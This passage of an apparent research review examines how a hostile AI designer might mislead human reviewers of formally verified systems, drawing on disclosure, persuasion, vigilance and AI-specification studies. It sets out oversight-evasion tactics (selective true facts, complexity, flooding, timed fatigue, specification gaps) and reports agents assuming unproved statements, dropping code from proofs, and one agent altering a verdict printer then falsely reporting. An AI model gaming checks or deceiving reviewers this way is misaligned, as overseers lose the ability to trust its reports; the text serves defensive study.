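Regulators often respond to hidden information by making disclosure compulsory. That would have achieved little here when senders had ten or more balls, because they already showed nearly as many as allowed. Likewise, a hospital that requires fifty proofs will get fifty, but the designer will still choose which ones. Farina and colleagues suggest requiring particular items instead, as a recruiter might ask about specific past jobs, though they warn that giving senders fewer items to choose from can also reduce what receivers learn. In theory, receivers did learn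 less when the number of balls fell from ten to three, but those three balls were random, whereas a hospital that demands a proof about the total dose has picked that property because it matters.

### When people hear nothing

The unravelling argument depends on receivers being suspicious enough to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this, and *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) built on their design. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. In theory, receivers should take silence to mean a 1.

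Jin, Luca and Martin found that senders who got no immediate feedback revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and benefited because receivers weren't sceptical enough. The problem tended to shrink when players could learn from feedback.

Farina and Leccese asked whether giving senders a second secret number would make hiding more obvious. If a company reports its sales in New York but not in Boston, investors can see that it chose to leave something out. Senders revealed more when they had two numbers instead of one. The share of all numbers revealed rose from 57.2% to 65%, and the share of 1s and 2s revealed rose from 16.5% to 33.4%.

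The receivers, however, had not become more sceptical. Whether there was one number or two, their guess after silence stayed close to 3, the average of all the numbers. That guess would be right only if silence carried no information about the hidden number. But if each number came up equally often, more than three quarters of the hidden numbers were 1s or 2s. Even on the most generous assumptions, the average hidden number in the one-number game was below 2.7, and it was probably near 2.

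Farina and Leccese also asked the players what they expected. The senders revealed more because they wrongly thought that receivers would be more suspicious of a visible gap. A designer that could predict reviewers better than these students would have kept hiding its low numbers. A hospital also can't count on its staff to notice that a designer has proved things about the alarm, the motor and the settings but not about the dose. A written list of required properties would help, because the hospital would refuse any design that left a line empty, and staff wouldn't have to interpret the omission.

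### True but vague

A designer can also describe a weak property in true words that make it sound strong. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements *paltering*. For example, a college that ranks tenth may call itself a "top 10 college". *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment on this kind of statement in which outright lies were impossible.

The sender had a number from 0 to 5 and again wanted the receiver to guess high. In the *precise* version, the sender could state the exact number or say nothing. In the *flexible* version, the sender could name any range that contained the number, so a sender with a 2 could truthfully say "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated receiver should conclude that the number is 2, since a sender with a 3 would have said "between 3 and 5". A naive receiver guesses 3.5, the middle of the range.

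Many senders used this trick, naming a range that ran from their own number up to 5. Some receivers saw through it, and others guessed as the naive receiver would. Naive receivers made smaller mistakes in the precise version, although senders there stayed silent more often. The model that Deversi and colleagues used predicts this. If senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent and the rest state their number, a naive receiver's average squared error is about 1.4, compared with 2.3 when senders can name ranges. Sophisticated receivers did no better in the precise version, and sometimes did worse, because they could infer more from a vague statement than from silence.

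Across all senders, precise language improved the accuracy of the guesses only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was significant among senders who played rationally or maximized their earnings. These senders were the majority, and a capable designer would resemble them. Receivers also became less naive over the 15 rounds, as they saw the results of each.

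The pump's "overdose protection" is a vague label of this kind. Precise language would require the designer to answer only in the hospital's own terms, by proving or failing to prove a limit on the total dose over 24 hours. Naive reviewers gain most from this, and a hospital can't easily tell beforehand which of its reviewers are naive. The experiment is a mild test of framing, because everyone in it knew what the numbers meant, whereas a reviewer may not know how the designer has defined a "session".

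### Announcing the reward first

Hart and colleagues predict that a receiver who rewards senders according to their evidence gains nothing by committing to the rewards in advance. Elif Osun and Erkut Ozbay (2021), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested this prediction in a simple version of the game, and it failed. Receivers judged senders more accurately when they set the reward for each possible piece of evidence beforehand, including the reward for showing none. Osun and Ozbay report that senders also earned more on average.

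Their explanation is that many people dislike lying, and that hiding bad evidence feels enough like lying to put them off. In the earlier example of the dean and the professors, professors with bad news were worth 30, but they hid it and were paid 50, the same as those who had no evidence.

Now suppose that professors with bad news would rather reveal it, as long as honesty costs them no more than 10. Without commitment this changes nothing. A dean who sees the bad news will pay exactly 30, so honesty costs at least 20 and the professors stay silent. But the dean can promise in advance to pay about 43 for bad news and 53 for no evidence. Honesty then costs 10, the professors with bad news reveal it, and the dean's average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. The promise has to be binding, because the dean will be paying 43 to people known to be worth 30. (The average salary in this example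 stays at 60, so it accounts for the gain in accuracy but not for the senders' higher earnings.)

A chapter of Osun's dissertation, *Essays on Information and Gender* (2023), reports a theoretical model by the two authors in which lying-averse senders produce the results the pair observed. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, found related behaviour in an experiment on workers who report private information to a principal. The rules allowed two equilibria, the one the principal wanted and another that was best for the workers. When the experimenters explicitly called a false report a lie, workers moved towards telling the truth and the principal earned more.

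This kind of commitment works by reducing what people lose by being honest, enough that those who already value honesty will choose it. If the professors in the example wouldn't give up anything to be honest, the dean's advantage disappears and the error goes back to 150. Developers may be able to train an AI to dislike deception, but a reviewer who could rely on that would have much less to fear from the designer. The experiment therefore gives little support to fixing a specification in advance as a safeguard against a hostile AI. The worst-case argument for doing so and the fixed threshold in the card game don't depend on the designer having any scruples.

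### Against a more capable sender

If students can mislead other students with three true facts out of fifty, a superintelligent designer with the same options can do so too, since it could at least copy them. The reassuring results carry over less securely, because receivers may have done well only where senders were honest or made mistakes. Student senders admitted to bad hands, held back misleading evidence that would have earned them money, and revealed low numbers because they wrongly feared that receivers would be suspicious.

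The recorded behaviour also gives a rough idea of how the same receivers would do against a better sender. In the card game, a sender who could choose the hand might pick a 9 and a 1. When the sender decided which card to show, receivers who saw a 9 almost always accepted, so this sender would succeed almost every time. When receivers decided, they checked the higher claim about 65% of the time and usually accepted if it was true. If they checked the lower one, they would see a 1 where the sender had claimed at least a 2, and would nearly always reject the hand. The sender would therefore succeed roughly two times in three. Checking the lower card did little for the receivers' earnings against random hands, but it would be their only protection against this sender.

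This changes which rule is best to set beforehand. Burdea and colleagues calculated that the best simple rule for receivers who picked the card was to check the higher claim and accept only if it was true, the card was at least a 7 and the sender claimed a good hand. That rule would have been right 84.8% of the time against the students, but it accepts the 9 and the 1 every time. Choosing the card by coin toss, and accepting if the claim about it is true and the sender claims a good hand, would have been right only 79.2% of the time. But the coin toss catches every bad hand at least half the time, as with the judge and the two witnesses, because the sender has to lie about at least one card. A reviewer who tuned a rule on ordinary designs, or on human opponents, would have wrongly chosen the first rule.

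People played the sender in all of these experiments. An experiment testing whether an AI can steer reviewers with valid proofs would have to limit the AI to choosing and describing facts that a proof checker had confirmed. If the AI could also lie, its successes might come from the lies. The reviewers would also need practice and high stakes, since students playing for about £13 or $30 a session may be more careless than a hospital's engineers.

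The receivers also knew everything that could vary, whether it was two cards or balls with four letters. Li and Schipper's buyers did not, because they had never heard of one of the product's features. Their protection came mainly from sellers who told them about it against the sellers' own interest.

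## Experiments on volume, complexity and reviewer fatigue

The students in those experiments had little to read: a card, up to three balls or a range of numbers. A designer can also disclose everything but make it hard to understand, or submit so much that the reviewer tires. Economists have tested deliberate complexity in the laboratory, and psychologists have studied tired and bored observers since the Second World War.

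### Twenty numbers instead of one

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) ran an experiment in which senders had to report the truth but could choose how complicated to make the report. In a laboratory at Harvard Business School, 294 participants played 30 rounds, randomly assigned each round to be sender or receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. A computer then filled the report with that many whole numbers, each between −10 and 10, that added up to the secret number. If the secret number was 2, the sender could show just a 2, or twenty positive and negative numbers that added up to 2. The receiver had a minute to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher. Both learned the secret number after each round.

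Senders put more than five numbers in 57% of reports and all twenty in a quarter of them. Senders with a 1 or a 2 chose at least fifteen numbers 72% of the time, compared with 11% for senders with a 9 or a 10. If receivers had treated complexity as a bad sign, the unravelling argument would have applied, and every sender with more than a 1 would have chosen a plain report.

| Numbers in the report | Share of reports | Average secret number | Average guess | Average size of error |
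|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 43% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.23 |
| 6 to 14 | 19% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| 15 to 20 | 38% | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.13 |

The average error was five times as large for the longest reports as for the shortest. The computer guessed at random for receivers who ran out of time, but even without those cases the average error on the longest reports was 0.91. The median guess was right for every secret number, so the typical receiver added up correctly. Senders profited from the minority who didn't, and a designer that offers the same pump to many hospitals may need only a minority of them to make mistakes.

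Jin and colleagues looked for two weaknesses in receivers. A naive receiver doesn't realize that senders use long reports to hide low numbers. An overconfident receiver may realize this but trusts a quick sum too much. Someone who hurriedly adds up twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because few senders with a 7 would have sent such a long report.

After the game, participants estimated the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. Only 12.6% estimated too high and so counted as naive. The average estimate was 2.5 and the true average was 3.6, so people were, if anything, too suspicious when asked about senders in general. During the game, however, receivers had guessed 4.2 on average for such reports. In a test of four sums of twenty numbers each, 33.8% of the 160 participants who took it overestimated how well they had done.

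To find out how much each weakness mattered, Jin and colleagues simulated receivers who made arithmetic mistakes as often as people did on the test and occasionally guessed at random. When long reports concealed a 4, 5 or 6, real receivers guessed 0.10 too high on average. Simulated receivers with neither weakness guessed 0.18 too low, because they allowed for the senders' motives. Making 12.6% of them naive hardly changed this, while making them overconfident raised their average guess to 0.02 too high. Overconfidence also fitted the real receivers' guesses better overall. Jin, Luca and Martin attributed the errors to overconfidence alone in an earlier version of the paper, and added naivety in the later one.

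For secret numbers of 1 to 3, though, the simulated receivers with neither weakness guessed 0.71 too high on average, compared with 0.77 for real receivers. A receiver who adds up wrongly when the secret number is 1 can only guess too high, so arithmetic slips favour the sender with the worst number. A hostile designer would be in that sender's position. A calculator would prevent these slips, but a warning about the designer's motives wouldn't. Jin and colleagues suggest offering receivers a calculator for a fee in a future experiment, and they expect overconfident people to undervalue it.

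The average error on the longest reports fell somewhat with practice, from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. Over the same period, senders with a 1 learned to choose longer reports.

Outside the laboratory, a document may be long for good reasons. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, note that company managers use complex disclosures sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform. Even in the experiment, where length served no honest purpose, refusing every report of more than five numbers would have turned away a quarter of the senders with an 8 or better. Those senders could have switched to a plain report without losing anything, but the designer of a complicated pump may be unable to do so.

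### Persuasion by volume

The amount of information can also sway people who don't have to add anything up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

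Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If we round the counts to 25 and 10, people heard about fifteen true claims and ten false ones under the information instruction, compared with about eight true and two false under the others.

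A designer whose claims must pass a proof checker would have to give up the false ones, but it might be just as persuasive without them. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims didn't add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. They seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. A designer that could cite 4,000 true properties would therefore probably keep most of its persuasive effect, although no model in the study was restricted to proven statements.

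A follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, pitted AI models against elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its answers, it changed opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead disappeared.

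Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the speaker had lied or made things up. Knowing more about the issue protected them little, since the AI's advantage was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed.

The result is only partly encouraging for a hospital considering a length limit, because the restricted AI still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, about 70% of the shift it achieved without restrictions. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so either might account for the difference. It tested political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, and a reviewer who knows about pumps and is accountable for mistakes may be harder to sway.

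### Long watches

A tired reviewer may miss a defect even in a short, clear document. During the Second World War, radar operators began to overlook aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Other laboratories have since found the same decline many times, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research.

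Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Observers may get worse at telling targets from non-targets, become more reluctant to report doubtful targets, or stop looking for a while. These explanations are hard to separate because most observers raise very few false alarms. Growing reluctance should reduce both false alarms and correct reports, but with so few false alarms to begin with, only the drop in correct reports is noticeable, so reluctance looks like a loss of ability. The cause matters to a hospital because telling reviewers to report every doubt could help if they have become reluctant, but not if they have stopped reading.

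The decline is much less certain in real work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues found only four earlier studies outside the laboratory (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024). Only one of the two radar studies found a decline. Airport screeners who worked for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes. In Norway, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers after a hundred cases, but their false alarms fell by 19%.

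Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 experts. Cancer detection did not decline significantly as experts read the mammograms of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break, which took most experts more than two hours. The experts also became faster, and the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. In half of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and recalls fell for both, so the order of the patients can't explain the change.

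The data are still consistent with a moderate decline. Assuming a steady trend, the confidence interval includes a drop of up to a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over 200 women. These experts also chose their own pace and breaks.

Radiology errors seem to be more common on very long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainees working shifts of more than ten hours, which compared their first readings of 8,062 images with the final readings. Major discrepancies were twice as common in the last two hours of a shift (2%) as earlier (1%). Another study, of 2.9 million examinations, linked both longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major errors. Both studies are observational, so harder cases could explain part of the difference.

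### When defects are rare

People also miss things because those things are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old cases, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment. Half of the cases in that sitting had cancer, and the radiologists missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

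The two settings also differed in other ways. The researchers could hardly avoid this, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer. But the result fits a large body of laboratory work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

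*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was none, but they were no worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, so the combined estimate is probably too high. The effect is still the best replicated finding on missed defects.

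Feedback after every trial made the shift larger, even though feedback reduced the decline over time in Mackworth's experiments. The shift probably grew because, when targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct, so people learn to expect nothing.

A designer can control how rare the defects in its submissions are. If it surrounds one bad definition with thousands of sound properties, the earlier arithmetic of flooding implies that the reviewer is less likely to reach the definition. The reviewer may also be less likely to object to it if they do. The forty small revisions to the pump would work the same way, since the reviewer would approve thirty-seven harmless ones before the fatal one. However, these experiments tested how well people find things by looking. The effect may be smaller or larger for spotting a bad definition, which takes reasoning.

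### The size of a code review

Software engineers have long advised keeping code reviews small. The best-known evidence comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which analysed about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when they had more lines to review, and Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. With that limit, the 26,000 lines that people have to trust in the Signal proofs would take at least 65 reviews.

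This evidence is weaker than that from the cancer screening studies, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Large changes often include copied, renamed or automatically generated code, which may have fewer defects per line. Reviewers might therefore find fewer defects per line in a long review without having missed more. Cohen's company also sold a code review tool. Researchers could find out whether reviewers miss more in long reviews by planting the same defects in the code for short and long ones.

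### Tiring a reviewer on purpose

Nobody in the studies of long watches and rare targets was trying to get anything past the observers. An experimenter or a hospital's schedule set the workload, and the targets appeared whether or not the observer was tired. A hostile designer could wait until the reviewer was most tired. It could also make every revision urgent, so that reviewers could no longer choose their own pace and breaks, a freedom that may have protected the English radiologists.

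Jin and colleagues tested a sender who wanted the receiver to make mistakes. The sender could only make a report longer, and couldn't decide when the receiver worked or how many harmless reports came first. The receivers also got better as the session went on, so the experiment shows the effect of complexity, not fatigue. Hackenburg and colleagues let an AI use volume against people, but the conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes.

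Neither experiment shows how much more a designer could achieve by deliberately causing fatigue. People have tried something like this outside the laboratory. In the xz backdoor case, an overworked volunteer came under pressure before his software was sabotaged. An experiment could let a sender choose the order and timing of forty submissions, then compare the reviewer's errors with those under a random schedule.

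### What reduces the errors

Shorter sessions can counter fatigue, but the breaks between them may also increase false alarms. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call restored performance, while urging people to pay attention did nothing. In the English data, false alarms rose again after breaks, with no sign that more cancers were found. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start and the end of a long session would amount to 28,400 extra recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length that the experts choose. A hospital reviewing pumps might well accept more false alarms, since asking an unnecessary question does less harm than approving a fatal pump, so its reviewers' greater suspicion just after a break could be useful.

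A second reader can catch lapses. If two people each miss 30% of defects and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same defect only 9% of the time. In practice the misses will be related, because some defects are hard for everyone. The radiologists' results suggest a mixture of lapses and hard cases. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were later found by all six readers, but each of the other eight was missed again by at least one. The two readers should also work separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe and others to help people find rare targets. Six failed, including having two people search together.

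The attempt that worked interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A hospital could start each review session with a few old specifications that have known gaps.

Alternatively, it could hide such gaps among the real submissions, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers, a method they suggest for auditing screening services. The hospital would learn roughly how often its reviewers miss something, but a precise figure would require many planted defects. Missing 15 out of 50 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%, and a reviewer who caught all 50 could still be missing 6%. The planted defects would also have to be as subtle as the designer's. If the designer is much cleverer than the staff who invent the planted defects, the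 test will make the reviewers look better than they are.

There is less evidence that planting defects improves detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each case. Making a rare defect feel common takes many planted cases, and reviewers have to read all of them.

A length limit removed the AI's lead over debaters, though the hospital would have to set the contents as well as the length. Waiting may also help. In the 2025 persuasion study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect on people who were contacted again fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Neither study tested a delay as a safeguard, and the designer would have to stay silent during it, but a hospital could reasonably hear the arguments on one day and decide on a later one.

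Busy people's preferred remedy will probably be an AI summary of the file. This reduces the reviewer's work but lets an AI choose what the reviewer sees. An AI that reduces 1,000 properties to ten has as many possible selections as a designer that submits only ten. If the AI shares the designer's aims, the hospital has gained nothing by demanding the full file. An independent AI would be safer, though its summary could still accidentally omit the definition of a session. None of these experiments tested such summaries.

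The calculator that Jin and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it shortens the work without choosing anything. It turns twenty numbers into their sum, and every calculator gives the same answer. A similar tool for specifications could replace each use of a defined term with its definition, so that the pump's dose limit would read "within one period of uninterrupted power". It could also list every definition changed since the last revision. Neither function needs an AI, and both would show the reviewer the fatal change, though the reviewer would still have to see why it matters.

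## Tests of AI-written specifications and of specifications closed to change

A tool that expands definitions helps a reviewer understand the properties in a file, but it can't add a property that nobody wrote. In 2026 several research groups measured how often AI-written specifications leave something out, and one project prevented its AI agents from changing the specifications they worked from. The agents in these studies mostly made honest mistakes, and researchers testing an attack usually planted the defect themselves. The studies are therefore better evidence about the gaps a hostile designer would find than about how well it could steer people into leaving them there.

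### Valid proofs of inadequate specifications

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue describes a bug or a missing feature in ordinary English, and the AI has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the AI can't see. Without a formal specification, the AI resolved 85.0% of the issues. With a correct one, it resolved 95.1%, averaged over three verification systems. When it had to write its own specification and prove that its code met it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, no better than without one.

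Part of the gain came from the specification showing which functions need work. Ma and colleagues also tried giving the AI only the names of those functions and files. The specification added 6.9 percentage points over the names alone in their main comparison and about 4 in a set of repeated runs. It added nothing on a second collection of larger tasks, which change nine functions on average instead of two. The AI resolved 61.2% of these tasks on its own and 56% to 60% with a correct specification, perhaps because the specification covered only the core of the task and drew the AI's attention away from the rest.

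To find out what was wrong with the AI's own specifications, Ma and colleagues asked it for just a specification and a program that provably met it. Three AI auditors then looked for faults in each specification, which passed if a majority accepted it. On average, only 56% passed. The programs rarely failed verification. In 2,000 attempts with one verification system, 1,998 programs passed, but the auditors accepted only 992 of the specifications. So about half the time, a valid proof came with an inadequate specification, even without any attempt to deceive.

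The auditors checked the specifications for five faults: excluding inputs that the program should handle, rejecting correct programs, accepting wrong ones, relying on false assumptions about the surrounding code, and covering too little of the task. Covering too little was by far the most common fault, at 42.5%, followed by rejecting correct programs, at 13.1%. None of the others exceeded 4%.

The AI made four of those 2,000 attempts on each issue. It wrote an acceptable specification every time for about a quarter of the issues, never for 28%, and on only some attempts for the remaining issues, nearly half the total. A hospital could ask for several specifications and compare them, since a requirement missing from one may appear in another. This would help against chance omissions, but copies of a hostile designer could all leave out the same requirement.

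### What an incomplete specification leaves free

One of the issues concerns Django, a framework for building websites. When a program deletes a record from its database, Django should also clear the record's ID from the copy in memory, so that the program can tell the record is gone. A shortcut for simple deletions skipped this step. The fix is a single line of code, but a full specification of it has at least four parts:

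- The ID is empty after the deletion.
- The reported number of deleted records is still correct.
- The program sends the database no extra query.
- A failed deletion leaves the ID as it was.

A program that clears the ID and then reports that it deleted a million records would satisfy a specification with only the first part. The proof would be valid because the specification doesn't restrict the number the program reports.

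Ma and colleagues had AI agents write three formal specifications of this fix, one for each verification system, and accepted all three for their benchmark. Two of them cover only the first two parts, so neither rules out a program that clears the ID even when the deletion fails. These specifications are good enough for a benchmark, which has to separate ordinary right answers from ordinary wrong ones, but a designer looking for a gap would have found this one.

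An honest AI usually does the right thing where a specification leaves it free. In one version of the experiment, the AI wrote both a specification and a code change. A stronger model later audited the specifications without seeing the code and rejected 63.6% of them. Only 22.3% of the code changes with rejected specifications failed the hidden tests, compared with 2.1% of those with accepted ones, and harder issues may account for some of the difference. The tests also missed many errors. When an auditor searched for inputs on which the unaided AI's code went wrong, the AI's success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Still, an honest AI's code fails much less often than its specification would allow, so its failure rate is a poor guide to what a hostile designer could do with the same specification.

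A specification can also be inadequate because people asked for the wrong thing. Someone reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, returned a probability threshold above 1, and suggested capping it at 1. The maintainers set that threshold to infinity instead, because it only marks the point at which the classifier labels nothing as positive. A specification written from the report and then closed to change would have required a value of at most 1, ruling out the maintainers' eventual solution.

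### Setting AI auditors on a specification

To build their benchmark, Ma and colleagues had AI auditors attack draft specifications without editing them. One auditor tried to write a wrong program that satisfied the specification, and another looked for cases where the specification conflicted with the English issue. The auditors hadn't seen the correct fix. The verifier ran every program they submitted, so nobody relied on their word that a specification was faulty. If a wrong program passed, it joined a permanent set of tests and the specification went back for revision.

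An auditor wrote twenty programs to test the strictest of the Django specifications. Some left the ID in place, some tried to delete twice, and one did the job and then ran forever. The verifier rejected eighteen, and the software couldn't translate another into a form the verifier could read. The remaining program passed. Ma and colleagues ran it against the project's own tests and found that it was correct but did things in a different order. Without those tests, they would have treated a correct program as evidence of a fault in the specification.

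Two wrong programs passed an earlier version of this specification. Both used information that a real program could get only by sending the database another query. The revised specification removes all access to that information rather than mentioning the two programs, so it also blocks variants that nobody tried, much as a limit on a pump's total dose does.

At the end of this process, the auditors found a wrong program that passed for only 2 of about 3,000 specifications, and neither specification went into the released benchmark. The number is low because earlier revisions had fixed the flaws the auditors found. The auditors were language models with a limited budget, and Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence rather than proof. There were too many specifications for anyone to check them all by hand.

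### When every proof passes and the software is wrong

In July 2026, Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet published *The Prover Is the Judge*, a study of AI agents that wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The prover established all 49,280 statements it had to check, but Philipp reports that some of the software was still wrong.

One fault was in the AI's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, called parameter sets. It encodes a message by packing bits into a list of numbers. The AI's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest parameter set. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with the correct output for given inputs, exposed the fault. The code passed these tests for the smallest parameter set, so someone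 who tested only that one would have missed the fault.

Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it may be more accurate to call it a missing property. The proofs about FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, such as numbers growing too large for their storage, and did not address whether the encoding was right.

The agents made a similar mistake in SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely. They swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed and the two computers appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed when the other computer ran OpenSSH, a widely used, independently written program.

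Something the AI hadn't produced revealed both faults, so the AI's misreading couldn't affect the answer. A hospital could similarly repeat old infusions on a new pump and compare the doses with the records. This works well against honest mistakes. But a hostile designer could build a pump that behaves correctly on every published test and fails elsewhere, so the hospital should keep some of its records private until the design is final.

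The agents also influenced what got verified in a cruder way. When one of them couldn't prove some statements, it had the prover assume them and then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed. After Philipp prohibited this, the agents began leaving parts of the code out of the proof. They seem to have been trying to pass verification, not to produce a harmful program, but they did it by reducing what had to be proved.

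### Integrity and adequacy

Philipp's next project, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), closed the specifications to change so that agents couldn't do this. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, built checkers for automated solvers. When a solver reports that no attack on a system exists, there is no attack to inspect, so the solver also produces a certificate, which a small checker tests. Here the checkers are the designs under review. Agents wrote all of the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either.

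A human reviewed each specification to see whether it expressed what was meant, while separate agents searched for counterexamples. Philipp then closed it to changes. After that, software blocked edits by the agents that had to satisfy it, so the restriction didn't depend on their obeying an instruction.

Philipp distinguishes a specification's adequacy from its *integrity*, which means that nobody has altered it since the review. Closing a specification to change protects only its integrity: "A wrong specification can be frozen." For example, a hospital's specification can omit batteries and still have perfect integrity.

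One specification, which defines the meaning of a language used inside a program verifier, went through six independent reviews before the project closed it and failed four of them. The software based on it reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, an agent constructed a false result that the system marked as both validated and certified. If the project had closed the specification after the agents' own tests passed, it would have locked in all the errors the reviews found.

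The reviews were independent only in that the agents worked separately. All the agents ran on models from one family, and Philipp warns that they may share blind spots. Older texts by human experts need review too. One definition in a published standard that the project used had a misplaced parenthesis, and a literal reading of another disagreed with a leading solver on 12,867 inputs.

To test the safeguards, the project ran 61 planted defects through them.

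| What the planted defect tried to do | Planted | Got through | Got through after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass off a false certificate | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Slip a false result through the translation step | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Change a closed specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hide a gap in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pass a test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Print a false verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

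The verified checkers and the translation check stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the ordinary software that enforced the project's rules missed 14 of the other 17. For example, it blocked some ways of changing a closed specification's file but not others, and nothing checked whether tests were meaningful.

The last column is less reassuring than it looks because the repairs were made to fix these same defects. The enforcement software still runs where the agents work, and Philipp acknowledges that an agent could deliberately disable it. A hospital that writes its specification before contacting the designer has an easier task because it can keep the official copy out of the designer's reach.

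Philipp first planned to use AI attackers that would invent their own deceptions, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one altered the part of a checker that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. This is the closest any of these studies came to an AI deceiving its reviewers, and the AI had been instructed to deceive. Philipp replaced the attackers with planted defects, which can test only attacks that someone has thought of.

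The most important case for a reviewer is one that Philipp described but didn't build. The specification for one of the checkers requires that whenever it accepts a certificate, the solver's answer is correct. A checker that rejects good certificates under some hidden condition satisfies this, because the specification restricts only what happens on acceptance. So does a checker that sends a copy of its input to someone else. Either program would come with a valid proof and pass any integrity check, since nobody had altered anything. By the worst-case argument, closing the specification doesn't make the worst permitted checker any worse, but this specification already permits one that leaks its input.

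Philipp's remedy is for the human reviewer to notice what the specification is missing. The reviewer could add a property requiring the checker to accept every valid certificate, which would rule out the saboteur but not the spy. They could also demand an argument that the checker has no hidden outputs.

### Reporting a conflict without editing

A closed specification may contain a real error, and the agent that has to satisfy it may be the first to notice. Under Philipp's rule, the agent may report a conflict, with evidence, but may not resolve it by editing the specification. Agents don't always loosen a specification when they have the chance. Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a specification and required it to prove that its program met the specification. In each of four runs of 500 issues, it kept at least 99.9% of the specification's clauses. Only one of the 2,000 submissions changed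 a clause and still passed both verification and the tests.

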